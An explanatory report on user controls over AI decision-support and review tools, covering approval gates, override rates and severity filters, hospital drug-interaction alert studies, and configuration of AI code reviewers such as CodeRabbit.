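# User controls over what AI decision-support and review systems may do

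## The kinds of control and what each one trades away

A decision-support system advises a person who still has to make the decision. Examples include hospital software that warns a doctor about two interacting drugs and a program that scores cases for a caseworker. A review system checks work that a person has already done, such as program code or a contract. Many of these systems now use artificial intelligence, and their users can often limit what they do. A scope control is a setting chosen in advance that limits what the system examines, reports or does. An approval gate holds an output or action until a person accepts it. An override is a person's decision to set aside or reverse a particular output. Each control has drawbacks. A scope control can hide a correct warning, and a person who must approve every output loses time and may stop reading closely.

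Contract review is a small-scale example of the trade. CoCounsel is an AI add-in for Microsoft Word that compares a contract with a playbook, a set of rules about the clauses a firm expects to see. According to Thomson Reuters' *Use CoCounsel for Microsoft Word for contract review*, the lawyer first picks a playbook, either the firm's own or a ready-made one. The software then marks each clause as missing, problematic or acceptable, and sorts the issues into high-risk, major and minor. For a major issue, selecting "Accept" inserts the suggested wording into the clause, and the lawyer can still reject the change afterwards with Word's Track Changes.

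A similar product, LegalOn, ranks its alerts High, Medium or Low and lets the user view only the High ones. According to LegalOn's *How to view contract review results*, High covers critical missing clauses and significant risks, while Medium covers points that it is generally more favourable to modify. A lawyer who views only High alerts to save time therefore misses some improvements that LegalOn itself recommends. Her choice of playbook can also leave gaps, which are harder to notice. If the playbook has no rule on data protection, she should expect no findings on it, and there may be no notice on the screen that the rule is missing. The approval step takes time because she has to read and click, and it protects her only to the extent that she reads what she approves.

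### Four questions to ask of a control

Controls differ first in when they act. Choosing a playbook comes before the review, and "Accept" comes before the output takes effect. Other controls work afterwards. LegalOn's *AI Revise* describes a feature that rewrites a clause at one click and lets the user undo the change immediately. Microsoft advises designers to let users customise globally what an AI system monitors and how it behaves, and to make recovery easy when the system is wrong.

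Control during operation is harder to use well. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise AI agents, programs that carry out many computer steps on a user's behalf. One agent let users take over its screen at any moment, but six of the eight said they were still unsure when to check. To catch an error as it happened, they had to keep watching, which defeated much of the purpose of handing over the task.

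Controls also differ in who holds them: the user, the team, the organisation or the vendor. In ContractSafe, another contract tool, only administrators can create and edit playbooks, and according to ContractSafe's *AI Contract Review Playbooks*, read-only users cannot run them. Vendors hold more control than users may notice. LegalOn sets the default rank of every alert, and according to *How to review contracts*, an earlier version of the product hid low-importance alerts by default, so a lawyer who never opened the filter menu would not have seen them.

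Controls also differ in strength. A soft stop is a warning that the user can override, often by giving a reason, while a hard stop requires someone else to release it. A soft stop lets careless users proceed, but a hard stop also delays users who are right until someone is available to release it. Designers often track the override rate, which is the share of warnings or recommendations that users set aside. A high rate may mean that users are ignoring good warnings or that the warnings are poor.

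Finally, a control can be either an enforced limit, which software outside the AI model applies, or an instruction that the model is supposed to follow. A display filter is an enforced limit because ordinary code removes the row whatever the model produced. A prompt that tells a language model to leave governing-law clauses alone is an instruction, and the model may not follow it. But if the model assigns the severity ranks, a filter that reliably hides everything marked "Low" will also hide any serious problem that the model wrongly ranked as "Low".

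### Consent and veto

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) used a ten-level scale that runs from a person doing everything to a machine acting alone. They applied it separately to four kinds of work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A system can therefore be highly automated in one kind of work and much less so in another. CoCounsel, for example, automates most of the analysis of a contract but leaves the decision to insert a revision with the lawyer. The researchers also argued that automation changes human activity as well as replacing it, and here the lawyer's work has changed from drafting to checking.

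At one level in the middle of the scale, the machine carries out its suggestion only if the person consents. At the next level, it carries out the suggestion unless she vetoes it within a limited time. If she does nothing, because she is busy, absent or unsure, the action goes ahead under veto but not under consent.

Many writers on AI oversight use other words for a similar distinction. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, describe a "human in the loop", who takes an active part in the system's decisions, and a "human on the loop", who monitors a system that runs independently and steps in when something looks wrong. They recommend a human on the loop for low risks. They also concede that review causes delay, which can itself be harmful in a medical emergency.

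A known problem with supervision by veto is deciding when to intervene. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods studied this problem in air traffic control, under plans that would give aircraft more freedom over their flight paths and have controllers manage only the exceptions. They called it a dilemma. A controller who steps in early interferes before anything has clearly gone wrong, while one who waits for clear evidence has less time to act on it.

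Consent also fails, although it looks safer. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight descent scenarios while responding to instructions from air traffic control. In every scenario, either the instruction contained incompatible goals or the automated flight systems carried it out inappropriately. The pilots often failed to notice these conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so let the machine's proposed actions stand. They did worst when the automation carried out the instruction inappropriately, above all when it did more than they expected. These were trained professionals who met a problem in every scenario. Problems are rarer in ordinary work, and there is little reason to expect people to be more alert for them there.

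Olson and Sarter attribute the failures to poor feedback from the system and to pilots' difficulty predicting what it would do. AI tools add to both problems. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) compare them with an MRI scanner. Radiologists learn the signs of a bad scan, so they can pause when they see that a patient is not holding his breath. AI recommendations usually carry no such signs, so users have little to tell them which outputs to override. As a result, they can rely on the system too little or too much. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on it too much, accepting its output without checking it enough.

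### When a system should act, ask or stay silent

An approval gate prompts the user, and a system can prompt too often. The standard analysis is Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example was LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, prompt the user, or fill in an appointment without asking.

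Take first the choice between acting and doing nothing. Let p be the probability that the user wants the service. Acting brings a gain, B, if she does want it, compared with doing nothing. It brings a loss, C, if she does not: a window opens over her work and she has to close it. Acting is better on average when

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (B + C).

The right-hand side is a threshold probability. If an unwanted interruption does three times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the system should be more than 75% sure that the user wants the interruption before it acts. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in another task, which raises the threshold, and that failing to act does more harm when the user is in a rush, which lowers it.

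Besides acting or doing nothing, a system can ask the user first. A question is usually less annoying than an unwanted action, but usually less useful than a wanted one. So instead of one threshold for how likely the user is to want the service, there are two, and asking is best between them.

An example with invented figures shows when asking is best. Suppose the right move, acting when the user wants it or staying silent when she does not, is worth 1, the wrong move is worth 0, and a question is worth 0.8 in either case. If p is the probability that she wants the system to act, acting is worth p on average, silence is worth 1 − p, and asking is worth 0.8. The system should stay silent when p is below 20%, act when it is above 80%, and ask in between. If the user is concentrating on something else, and a question about an action she does not want is therefore worth only 0.6, asking is best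 only when p is between 33% and 75%.

Horvitz let users adjust this calculation by entering their own values for the outcomes, or set the two thresholds directly. They could also switch LookOut to a manual mode, in which it acted only when they clicked its icon. In this mode it could still display a mark whenever it would have acted automatically, so a cautious user could see what the automatic mode would do before turning it on. If a user ignored a question, the program waited a while and then withdrew, so silence counted as a refusal.

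In the analysis, LookOut asked the user whether she wanted an appointment, and she knew the answer. Many approval gates lack this advantage because they ask questions the user may not be able to answer, such as "is this edit safe?"

### What a filter has to achieve

Review systems raise the same problem many times over, since they can produce hundreds of findings at once. A false alarm is a finding that is not a real problem, and a miss is a real problem that the system does not show. Precision is the share of the findings shown that are real, and recall is the share of the real problems that the system shows. Some systems score each case and flag those above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Severity tiers, the ranks that determine whether and how a finding or warning appears, can involve the same tradeoff. Hospitals use them for drug warnings.

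The reason to accept more misses is to reduce fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many unimportant warnings or requests. Someone who has dismissed thirty pointless findings may dismiss the thirty-first without reading it. Hiding some findings can therefore lead to more repairs, but only if closer attention to the remaining findings adds more repairs than hiding the others prevents.

Suppose the system has found N real problems, scattered among false alarms. Without a filter, users act on a share r0 of them, so they fix N × r0. A filter keeps a share s of the real problems on the screen, and users act on a share r1 of those, so they fix N × s × r1. The filter helps only if

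s × r1 > r0.

In an invented example, a system reports 200 findings, of which 20 are real, so its precision is 10%. Users are tired of the 180 false alarms, so they act on only 30% of the real problems and fix 6. A filter then cuts the list to 40 findings, of which 16 are real. Precision rises to 40%, and s is 16 out of 20, or 0.8. Users find the shorter list worth reading, so they act on 75% of the real problems in it and fix 12. This makes s × r1 equal to 0.6, twice the earlier 0.3, but users never see the 4 real problems that the filter removed.

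With these figures the filter breaks even when r1 reaches 37.5%. The whole benefit comes from the change in what users do. If they ignored findings for some other reason, such as a deadline that left no time for repairs, r1 would stay at 30% and they would fix fewer than five problems instead of six. Since r1 cannot exceed 100%, a filter that keeps 80% of the real problems cannot increase the number fixed by users who already act on 90% of them, although it may still save them reading time.

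Counting problems treats them as equally serious, which they rarely are. Suppose that 19 of the 20 problems in the example would each cause a loss of 1 unit and the last would cause a loss of 50. If the filter happens to hide the last one, users avert 12 units of loss. Without the filter, they averted 30% of 69 units on average, or nearly 21. They are now worse off, even though they fix twice as many problems. A severity filter is meant to prevent this, and it works if its rankings match the real stakes.

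The missing problems also don't show up in the figures a team normally watches. Users accept more of what they see, the override rate falls, and the tool looks better. To learn s, someone has to check the hidden findings. In the example there are 160, of which 4 are real. A random sample of 40 would include one real problem on average, but almost a third of such samples would include none, so a single clean audit is weak evidence that no real problems were hidden.

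### When asking for approval pays

An approval gate has a condition of its own. Let p now be the probability that an action will do harm, L the loss if it does, d the probability that the person asked will catch the harmful action, and c the cost of asking, mainly time and interruption. Without a gate, the expected loss is p × L. With one, the cost of asking falls due every time, and the harm still gets through whenever the person misses it, so the total is c + p × L × (1 − d). The gate is worth having when the second figure is smaller than the first, which reduces to

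p × L × d > c.

If p = 1%, L = 1,000 and c = 3, again invented figures, the expected loss without a gate is 10. A reviewer who catches 80% of harmful actions saves 8 at a cost of 3, so the gate is worth its cost. A reviewer who catches 20% saves only 2, so the gate loses money while everyone believes that someone is checking. The gate breaks even at a catch rate of 30%. Designers seldom know the catch rate, d, though researchers have measured it for people who approve coding agents' actions. The formula also omits the cost of harmless actions that a nervous reviewer refuses.

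d is awkward because it depends on how often the system asks. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions a day, of which ten carry an expected loss of 10 each and ninety an expected loss of 1 each. Asking about the ninety is never worthwhile, because each question costs 3 and even a perfect reviewer would save only 1. If the system asks about all hundred and the reviewer's catch rate falls to 20%, asking saves 38 a day and costs 300. If it asks only about the risky ten and the reviewer, less tired, catches 80%, asking saves 80 and costs 30. The ninety low-risk questions waste time and also make the reviewer less likely to catch problems in the risky ten.

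Standing rules are the usual way to avoid asking the user pointless questions. A standing rule is an instruction, such as "allow", "ask" or "never", that covers a class of future actions. An "allow" or "never" rule spares the user a question about each action in the class. But a standing rule treats every action in the class the same way even though their risks may differ, and the person who writes it has to guess those risks in advance.

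Long tasks complicate the calculation further, because one early error can spoil everything after it. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish ten steps without an error only about 60% of the time. Zhou and colleagues extended Horvitz's approach to this case. They had seen users regularly confirm the result, search the history for the first error, correct it, and wait while the agent redid the rest. Checking more often adds confirmation time but can shorten the search and reduce the work to be redone. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the task to find the checkpoints that minimise the expected total time. In their five-step illustration, where the steps differ in reliability, a user who has verified the first step should next check after steps 2, 3 and 5.

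The researchers then tested the method on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents in online shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each participant tried both the scheduled checks and a single check at the end. Scheduled checks cut completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 preferred them. This is decent evidence that a few well-placed checks can work better than a single check at the end, at least for tasks with a clear right answer.

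It is less informative about safety, because the model assumes that a person who checks a step can tell whether it is correct, which sets d at 1. In the team's own preliminary study, participants failed to identify an error in 5 of 40 trials. In three of those, all in the cooking game, they noticed that the result was odd but expected the agent to correct itself later, so they missed where it had first gone wrong. The model also measures every error by the time spent finding, correcting and redoing, which is a better measure for a badly cropped photograph than for a payment to the wrong account.

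## Drug-interaction warnings in hospitals

Hospitals have decades of experience with severity tiers, soft stops and hard stops. When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the prescribing software checks it against the patient's other drugs and warns her if two of them interact, meaning that one alters the effect of the other. In most research on these warnings, the software looks up each pair of drugs in a table of rules and does not learn from data. The findings are therefore relevant to AI tools mainly for what they show about people who receive many warnings but need few of them.

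### How a pair of drugs becomes a warning

The table of interactions, called a knowledge base, often comes from a commercial vendor and gives each pair of drugs a severity rank. The rank determines how the prescribing software displays the warning. In a fully tiered system, the most dangerous pairs trigger a hard stop, those in the middle trigger a soft stop that requires a reason, and the mildest trigger a passive note that does not interrupt the doctor.

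Dutch hospitals instead share a single national table of drug interactions. Heleen van der Sijs's *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2009) describes how it worked at Erasmus MC, a university hospital in Rotterdam where she led the prescribing project. She began her research after doctors admitted that they often overrode warnings without reading them. The table gives each interaction a letter from A to F for seriousness and a number from 0 to 4 for the strength of the evidence. By default, a pair of drugs produces a warning only if they interact and the interaction calls for some action. A doctor who ordered the antifungal drug itraconazole for a patient already taking tacrolimus, which prevents transplant rejection, would see a window with both drugs, their doses and a recommendation. The doctor could cancel the new order, stop the old drug, or override the warning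 without giving a reason.

According to *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, vendors rate the severity of interactions for generic situations because they lack the patient's clinical details, and the field has no consensus on how many severity levels there should be. A hospital can change these starting ranks. Parke, Santiago and colleagues (2015), in *Reduction of clinical support warnings through recategorization of severity levels*, report that an expert panel at one medical centre lowered the rank of 99 of the centre's 201 most frequent alerts.

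However, a hospital can use only the settings its software provides. The version at Erasmus MC could turn an alert off for the whole hospital but not for one department. It also could not read laboratory results, so it warned about drugs that raise potassium even when the patient's potassium was low. Individual doctors had no settings to change and could only override alerts.

### What severity tiers change

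*Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals in the same group. Both used the same table of interactions, but only one varied how it displayed alerts according to severity. Across 71,350 alerts, doctors at that hospital complied with 29%, compared with 10% at the other. For the most severe alerts, the compliance rates were 100% and 34%.

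The 100% acceptance rate follows from the design, since these alerts were hard stops. But they were too few to explain the overall gap. Patient Safety Solutions' commentary on the study, *Overriding Alerts…Like Surfin' the Web* (2009), reports that they made up only 0.2% of alerts. The gap also appears one tier down, where doctors at the tiered hospital could override an alert but still accepted 29%, compared with 10% at the other hospital.

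The cause of this second gap is less clear. The researchers did not assign doctors to the two displays at random, and the hospitals differed in their staff and patients. Accounts of the untiered hospital also conflict. According to Patient Safety Solutions, the hospital's alerts did not interrupt doctors, but according to other descriptions, every alert interrupted them and required them to give a reason. If the first account is right, the study mostly measured the effect of interrupting doctors, rather than the effect of interrupting them less often and making serious alerts look different.

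Labelling alerts by seriousness seems to help less on its own. In another study in her thesis, van der Sijs added this label to the text of each alert. Doctors were better informed, but they overrode more alerts than before. The extra overrides may have been sensible if they were of minor alerts.

Edrees, Amato and colleagues (2020), in *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, studied an academic health centre that had just moved to a commercial prescribing system. Under the old system, alerts for the most dangerous drug pairs were hard stops. The new system let doctors override these alerts, and they did so 87% of the time, so they had complied earlier largely because the old system blocked them.

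Hospitals can also use tiers to decide which alerts to remove. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) covers the five months before and after an urban medical centre stopped showing its middle tier of alerts. The share of orders with an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. The acceptance rate rose from 5.3% to 7.4%, but the total number of accepted alerts probably fell. If each order with an alert had only one, doctors accepted about 13.6 alerts per 1,000 orders before the change and 11.8 after. The acceptance rate would have had to reach 8.5% to offset the drop in alerts.

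The change may still have been justified. Some of the lost acceptances could have been unnecessary changes to a safe prescription, and doctors saved time on every alert they no longer saw. But a higher acceptance rate does not by itself show that a filter has made patients safer, for the reason given in the filtering condition above.

### Reading an override rate

In a review of 17 publications, van der Sijs found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. In one hospital, the override rate rose from about 50% to 75% over five years, which is consistent with growing alert fatigue.

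*Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era* (Bryant, Fletcher and Payne, 2014) covers four days at a large teaching hospital system, during which 461 physicians entered 18,354 medication orders and saw 2,455 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. They overrode 93% of the alerts, including 95.1% of those about interactions between drugs. Although the hospitals had already made intensive efforts to customise the commercial alert system and reduce the number of alerts, the override rate was as high as the rates reported more than ten years earlier.

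The physicians saw only 1.3 alerts a day on average, and those who saw more were not significantly more likely to override them. The researchers concluded that alert fatigue did not seem to contribute to overrides. Their data are evidence against a simple form of fatigue, in which each extra alert makes a doctor less attentive that week, but they cannot rule out that years of poor alerts had taught nearly everyone to dismiss alerts.

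Many of the overrides may also have been correct. Pharmacy Times' *Customization of Drug Interaction Software* (2011) gives the example of an alert about aspirin with clopidogrel, two drugs that prevent blood clots. Nearly everyone who takes clopidogrel also takes aspirin, because doctors want the combined effect. A doctor could therefore override this alert every time without making a mistake.

*Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a larger example, a teaching hospital where prescribers overrode 88.2% of the 38,409 alerts that the system ranked as very severe between 2019 and 2021. Pharmacists made a recommendation to the doctor in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. One combination of two kinds of blood thinner produced almost half the alerts.

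A doctor who overrides an alert may still follow its advice, in which case the alert worked even though it was logged as a failure. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, studied a Saudi hospital where physicians overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. The reasons they gave included "Will Monitor as Recommended", which was the most common at 33%, and adjusting the dose as recommended, at 27.1%.

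Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, collected 177 different reasons for overriding drug-interaction alerts from ten clinical sites. They found that many of these reasons committed the doctor to a later step, such as a blood test, which the doctor then had to order separately. Other reasons left the matter to a colleague, who often could not see the override reason. Some had nothing to do with drug interactions. A system could let the doctor order a follow-up test from the alert itself.

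Reviewers have to read the patient's record to find out whether an override was right. Slight, Seger and colleagues did this for *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (2013), in primary care practices that had already removed many unimportant alerts. They picked the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates and checked eight overrides from each. Reviewers judged 68.2% of the 496 overrides appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as a sharp fall in blood pressure.

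Results were worse at the health centre studied by Edrees and colleagues. According to AHRQ PSNet (2020), a US government site on patient safety, clinicians there overrode nearly 96% of more than 16,000 interaction alerts. Reviewers judged 45.4% of the overrides appropriate, but only 0.5% of those for the most dangerous drug pairs. The override rate for those pairs was almost the same as the rate for very severe alerts at the teaching hospital where pharmacists seldom objected. Overrides can therefore be mostly harmless in one place and mostly unjustified in another, even when the rates are similar.

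An inappropriate override usually does no harm, but it is riskier than an appropriate one. Edrees and colleagues found 5.1 adverse drug events (injuries from medication) per 100 overrides. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a systematic review, includes an intensive-care comparison for interaction alerts, with 11.4 potential or definite adverse events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.0 per 100 appropriate ones. Reviewers who know that a patient was harmed may judge the override more harshly, which could account for part of the difference.

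In *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit*, Wong, Wright and colleagues (2017) found no harm after 43 overrides of alerts about contraindicated drug combinations, which doctors should not normally prescribe. But if 5% of such overrides led to harm, there would still be about a one in nine chance of finding no harm in a sample of 43.

Alerts can be useful even when doctors override most of them. In the four-day study, doctors did not override 175 alerts, some of which may have prevented an injury. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, an evidence review, finds moderately strong evidence that electronic prescribing with decision support reduces medication errors, but only weak evidence that it prevents adverse drug events.

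### The trial of a near-hard stop

If doctors override even the most important alerts, a hospital may want to make overriding harder. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested this in a randomised trial published in 2010. They chose the anti-clotting drug warfarin and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to have bleeding complications. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, Strom called this "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter."

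The researchers randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to two groups. In the control group, a doctor who ordered both drugs got the usual intervention from a pharmacist. In the other group, the software blocked the order unless the doctor certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both. The team called this a "nearly hard stop".

The clinicians wrote 8,826 prescriptions for one drug or the other, and 342 of these triggered an alert. The researchers counted a response as desirable if the doctor did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the near-hard-stop group, 57.2% of responses were desirable, compared with 13.5% in the control group.

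After six months, the university's research ethics board stopped the trial because four patients in the near-hard-stop group had gone without a drug when they needed it, two without warfarin and two without the antibiotic. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports that the delays lasted up to three days. None of the four patients was harmed as a result. The board had at first rejected the study because it thought the near-hard stop was so obviously effective that it would be unethical to give some patients only the usual pharmacist intervention.

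The trial is strong evidence that a block changes what doctors order, but much weaker evidence about whether patients benefit, because its ten-minute measure counts a doctor who wrongly gives up on a needed drug as a success. Of the 194 alerts in the near-hard-stop group, 111 led to the desired response, compared with about 26 expected at the control group's rate. The stop therefore produced about 85 extra changes and at least four delays. Judging whether the changes were worth the delays would require knowing how many of those 85 patients would have bled, and the response rates don't measure that.

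Some patients need both drugs. Strom gave patients with HIV as an example and said about 300 patients a year still received the combination at the university's two hospitals. The approval-gate formula in the previous section left out the downside of refusing a harmless action, which was large enough here to end the trial.

A warning system can also require doctors to talk to someone before they override an alert. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) studied a system at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan that required a password to override certain alerts. *Drug Interaction Alerts Overload?* explains that doctors had to get the password from a pharmacist, who told them in detail why the drug combination was dangerous. Doctors still overrode these alerts at a high rate. These overrides are probably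 better informed than a quick click, because the doctor has heard the objection, but each one takes two people's time. The researchers suggested turning off repeat alerts when a doctor has already overridden the same drug pair for the same patient.

### The dispute over switching alerts off

A hospital might try to reduce alert fatigue by switching off alerts that everyone overrides. In a study first published in 2008, van der Sijs tested whether clinicians could agree on which alerts to remove. She selected 24 frequent kinds of drug-interaction alert, which accounted for 72% of the 1,963 alerts that doctors at Erasmus MC had overridden in one month. She asked six internists, six cardiologists, six surgeons and six hospital pharmacists whether the hospital could safely turn off each kind for everyone.

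No more than 13 of the 24 people would have switched off any one alert. Overall, they would have switched off an alert in 145 of their 576 judgements, or about a quarter. Six of the doctors, including four of the surgeons, did not want to switch off any alerts.

The table gives the votes on six of the alerts. F is the most serious rank, and each specialty had six votes.

| Drugs in the alert | Rank | Internists | Cardiologists | Surgeons | Pharmacists | Total |
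|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective beta-blockers with insulin | B | 3 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 13 |
| Beta-blockers with anti-inflammatory painkillers | C | 5 | 3 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| Coumarin blood thinners with amiodarone or propafenone | D | 3 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Potassium with potassium-saving diuretics | F | 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 11 |
| Alpha-blockers with beta-blockers or calcium channel blockers | B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
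| Tacrolimus with drugs that slow its breakdown | D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An alert's official rank was a poor guide to whether people wanted to keep it. The potassium alert has the highest rank, yet all six pharmacists would have turned it off. Internists explained that the alert was redundant for them because they routinely measure potassium in hospital patients and prescribe the drug combination that triggers it to those whose level is low. Surgeons admitted that they did not measure potassium regularly and wanted to keep the alert.

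Some drug combinations are intentional in one specialty and dangerous elsewhere. A cardiologist may combine a beta-blocker with verapamil to slow the heart, while a doctor in another department may combine them by accident. The alert about alpha-blockers covers a combination that neither prescriber may think about, because a urologist prescribes the alpha-blocker for an enlarged prostate and an internist prescribes the other drug.

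These differences are an argument for settings by specialty. The internists agreed on four alerts they would turn off for themselves, which would have reduced the alerts they overrode by 19% on average. This is a modest gain, and the hospital's software could not turn off alerts for internists alone.

Even clinicians who know about an interaction may need an alert. Many respondents wanted to remove an alert because they already knew about the interaction, but van der Sijs cites a British study in which 57% of prescribing errors came from carrying out the right plan wrongly, for instance because the clinician was busy or interrupted. Experts can make such slips as easily as beginners. Residents, who had less experience, were also more willing than specialists to switch alerts off, which suggests that individual control could remove warnings from the people who most need them.

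This objection is strong against letting each doctor hide any alert she likes, but weaker against removing alerts for errors that another check, such as a routine blood test, already catches. How safe it is to switch off the potassium alert depends on whether the ward actually does the test.

### Filters that use the patient's record

A filter that could check for the blood test would avoid part of this dispute. The teaching hospital where pharmacists seldom objected to overrides found two main causes of its false alarms. Its software checked for interacting drugs over too long a period, and it did not account for patient data such as the QTc, a heart measurement that shows whether certain drugs are raising the risk of a dangerous rhythm. Software that checks a week in each direction can warn about two drugs that the patient takes one after the other. A shorter window for that pair would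 remove the alert for everyone who has finished the first drug.

*Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* recommends adding age, kidney and liver problems, other illnesses and relevant genetic variants. Such rules are easy to inspect, but they depend on complete and current records. A missing test result should not be treated as normal, and a result from last month may no longer be accurate.

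Machine learning could combine more of these facts into a score and show only the alerts above a threshold. Training it on past overrides would be a mistake for the most dangerous drug pairs, although these are the easiest data to use because every hospital system has them. At the health centre that Edrees and colleagues studied, a model that accurately predicted overrides would hide most alerts for these pairs, even though reviewers judged almost none of the overrides appropriate. Judgements from chart review would be better training data, but they take expert time and reviewers can still disagree.

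A language model could also read a doctor's notes and find her reason for combining two drugs. It might then hide the alert because of a note that is out of date or that another doctor copied from an old record, and the doctor would lose the chance to notice the mistake. A safer first use would be to show the alert with the relevant note or test result, so the doctor can decide faster.

Before a hospital lets any such filter hide alerts, it can run the filter silently. Doctors still see every alert, while the software records which ones it would have hidden and reviewers check them. The reviewers may find alerts that the filter would have hidden but that doctors accepted for good reason. A silent run cannot show how doctors would behave with fewer alerts, so the hospital still has to compare outcomes after it turns the filter on.

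That comparison needs many cases. Suppose adverse events follow 2% of the alerts that a filter would hide, the rate after appropriate overrides in the intensive-care study, and hiding the alerts raises this to 3%. A trial would need about 3,800 such alerts in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual level of statistical significance. A hospital that reviews a few hundred hidden alerts can find gross errors in a filter but could easily miss a 50% increase in harm.

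## AI code review: choosing rules and filtering findings

Programmers can change far more of an AI code reviewer's behaviour than the doctors at Erasmus MC could change in their drug alerts. A programmer proposes a change to shared code as a pull request, which shows the old and new lines together. Colleagues comment on it, and someone approves it before it is merged into the main code. An AI reviewer adds comments too, usually on particular lines and often with replacement code. The programmer can edit the code, reply, or ignore the comment.

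A language model writes the review comments, but other steps come before and after it. *BitsAI-CR* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes the reviewer that ByteDance built for its own programmers. The reviewer splits a code change into blocks, adds the surrounding function for context and marks each line as new, deleted or unchanged. One model then looks for problems, a second decides which comments to keep, and a final step removes near-duplicates. A setting can therefore limit what the model reads, what it looks for, or which comments reach the programmer.

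### The settings, from trigger to merge

CodeRabbit is a commercial reviewer that a team configures with a file stored alongside its code. According to CodeRabbit's *Configuration V2 reference*, it reviews pull requests automatically unless the team turns this off. ChatGPT-CodeReview, an add-on for the code-hosting site GitHub, can instead wait until someone attaches a label such as "gpt review", as Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?*

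Path filters control which files CodeRabbit reads. By default it skips binaries, machine-generated code and lock files, which list the exact versions of outside code that a program uses. These defaults can also exclude a hand-written file by accident. One pattern matches the eight-character codes that build tools add to file names, so it would also match "assets/index-settings.js", because "settings" has eight letters.

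Filters can also combine in unexpected ways. CodeRabbit warns that a team will get no review if it excludes all JSON files but includes "package.json". The include rule limits the review to "package.json", and the exclude rule then removes that file.

A team can attach written guidelines to a folder, such as an instruction to check authentication in code that handles web requests. It can also point CodeRabbit to an existing standards document or define a check that every change must pass. Unlike a path filter, a written guideline is not an enforced limit. It can also have less effect than a team expects, since telling CodeRabbit not to comment on missing documentation in a folder does not turn off its separate check of how much of the code has documentation.

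For severity, CodeRabbit offers three profiles instead of a numerical threshold. "Quiet" posts only the most important comments on the code itself and groups the others in a summary. "Chill", the default, gives balanced feedback, and "assertive" adds comments that may feel nitpicky. By default, CodeRabbit lists the files it skipped but not the comments it suppressed, although a team can turn on a list of those too.

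The last setting controls whether CodeRabbit can block a change. If a team turns on automatic approvals, CodeRabbit requests changes when it has a blocking finding. It approves once the programmer has resolved the required discussions and the other checks pass. The team can limit approval to changes below a chosen risk level, but CodeRabbit assigns each change's risk level. By default, authors can tell CodeRabbit to approve their own changes, within any risk limit the team has set, and a review that stops because of an error does not block the merge.

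### One configuration, line by line

The change *ci* added CodeRabbit to Eigen, an open-source C++ library for linear algebra. The table lists some of the CodeRabbit settings.

| Setting | What it does | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| `drafts: false` | Skips changes that the author has marked as unfinished | Early mistakes, when they are easiest to fix |
| `auto_incremental_review: false` | Reviews only the first version of each change | Bugs in later versions, unless someone requests another review |
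| `base_branches: master` | Reviews only changes to the main line of code | Problems in changes to other branches |
| `!doc/snippets/**` | Leaves out code examples in the documentation | Errors that readers may copy |
| "Skip style nits and C++17+" | Asks the model to avoid style comments and, presumably, suggestions that need newer versions of C++ | Those comments, if the model complies |
| `profile: chill` | Uses the default level of feedback | The extra comments that "assertive" would post |
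| `request_changes_workflow: false` | Keeps comments advisory | Nothing, but a programmer can merge without answering them |

The second setting leaves the largest gap, because a programmer can introduce a new bug while fixing the problems found in the first review. Eigen's maintainers chose it because their contributors often upload many unfinished versions, and reviewing each one would use up the hourly allowance on CodeRabbit's free plan.

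Copying another project's configuration is risky for a similar reason. CodeRabbit's sample configuration for a documentation site excludes the ".github" folder, where projects keep scripts that run automatically. This may suit a site that is mostly text, but in a software project the same line would stop CodeRabbit from commenting on a script that leaks a password.

### Settings for the project or for each programmer

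Google faced these choices earlier with static analysis, which checks code for known error patterns without running it. Caitlin Sadowski and colleagues described Google's platform in *Tricorder* (2015) and *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018). Google judged each checker by what programmers did with its findings. If a programmer saw a finding and took no positive action, Google counted the finding as an "effective false positive", even if it was technically correct.

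Google required checkers that commented during code review to keep effective false positives below 10%. Programmers could click "Not useful" on a finding, and Google could turn off a checker that drew too many of these clicks until its developers improved it.

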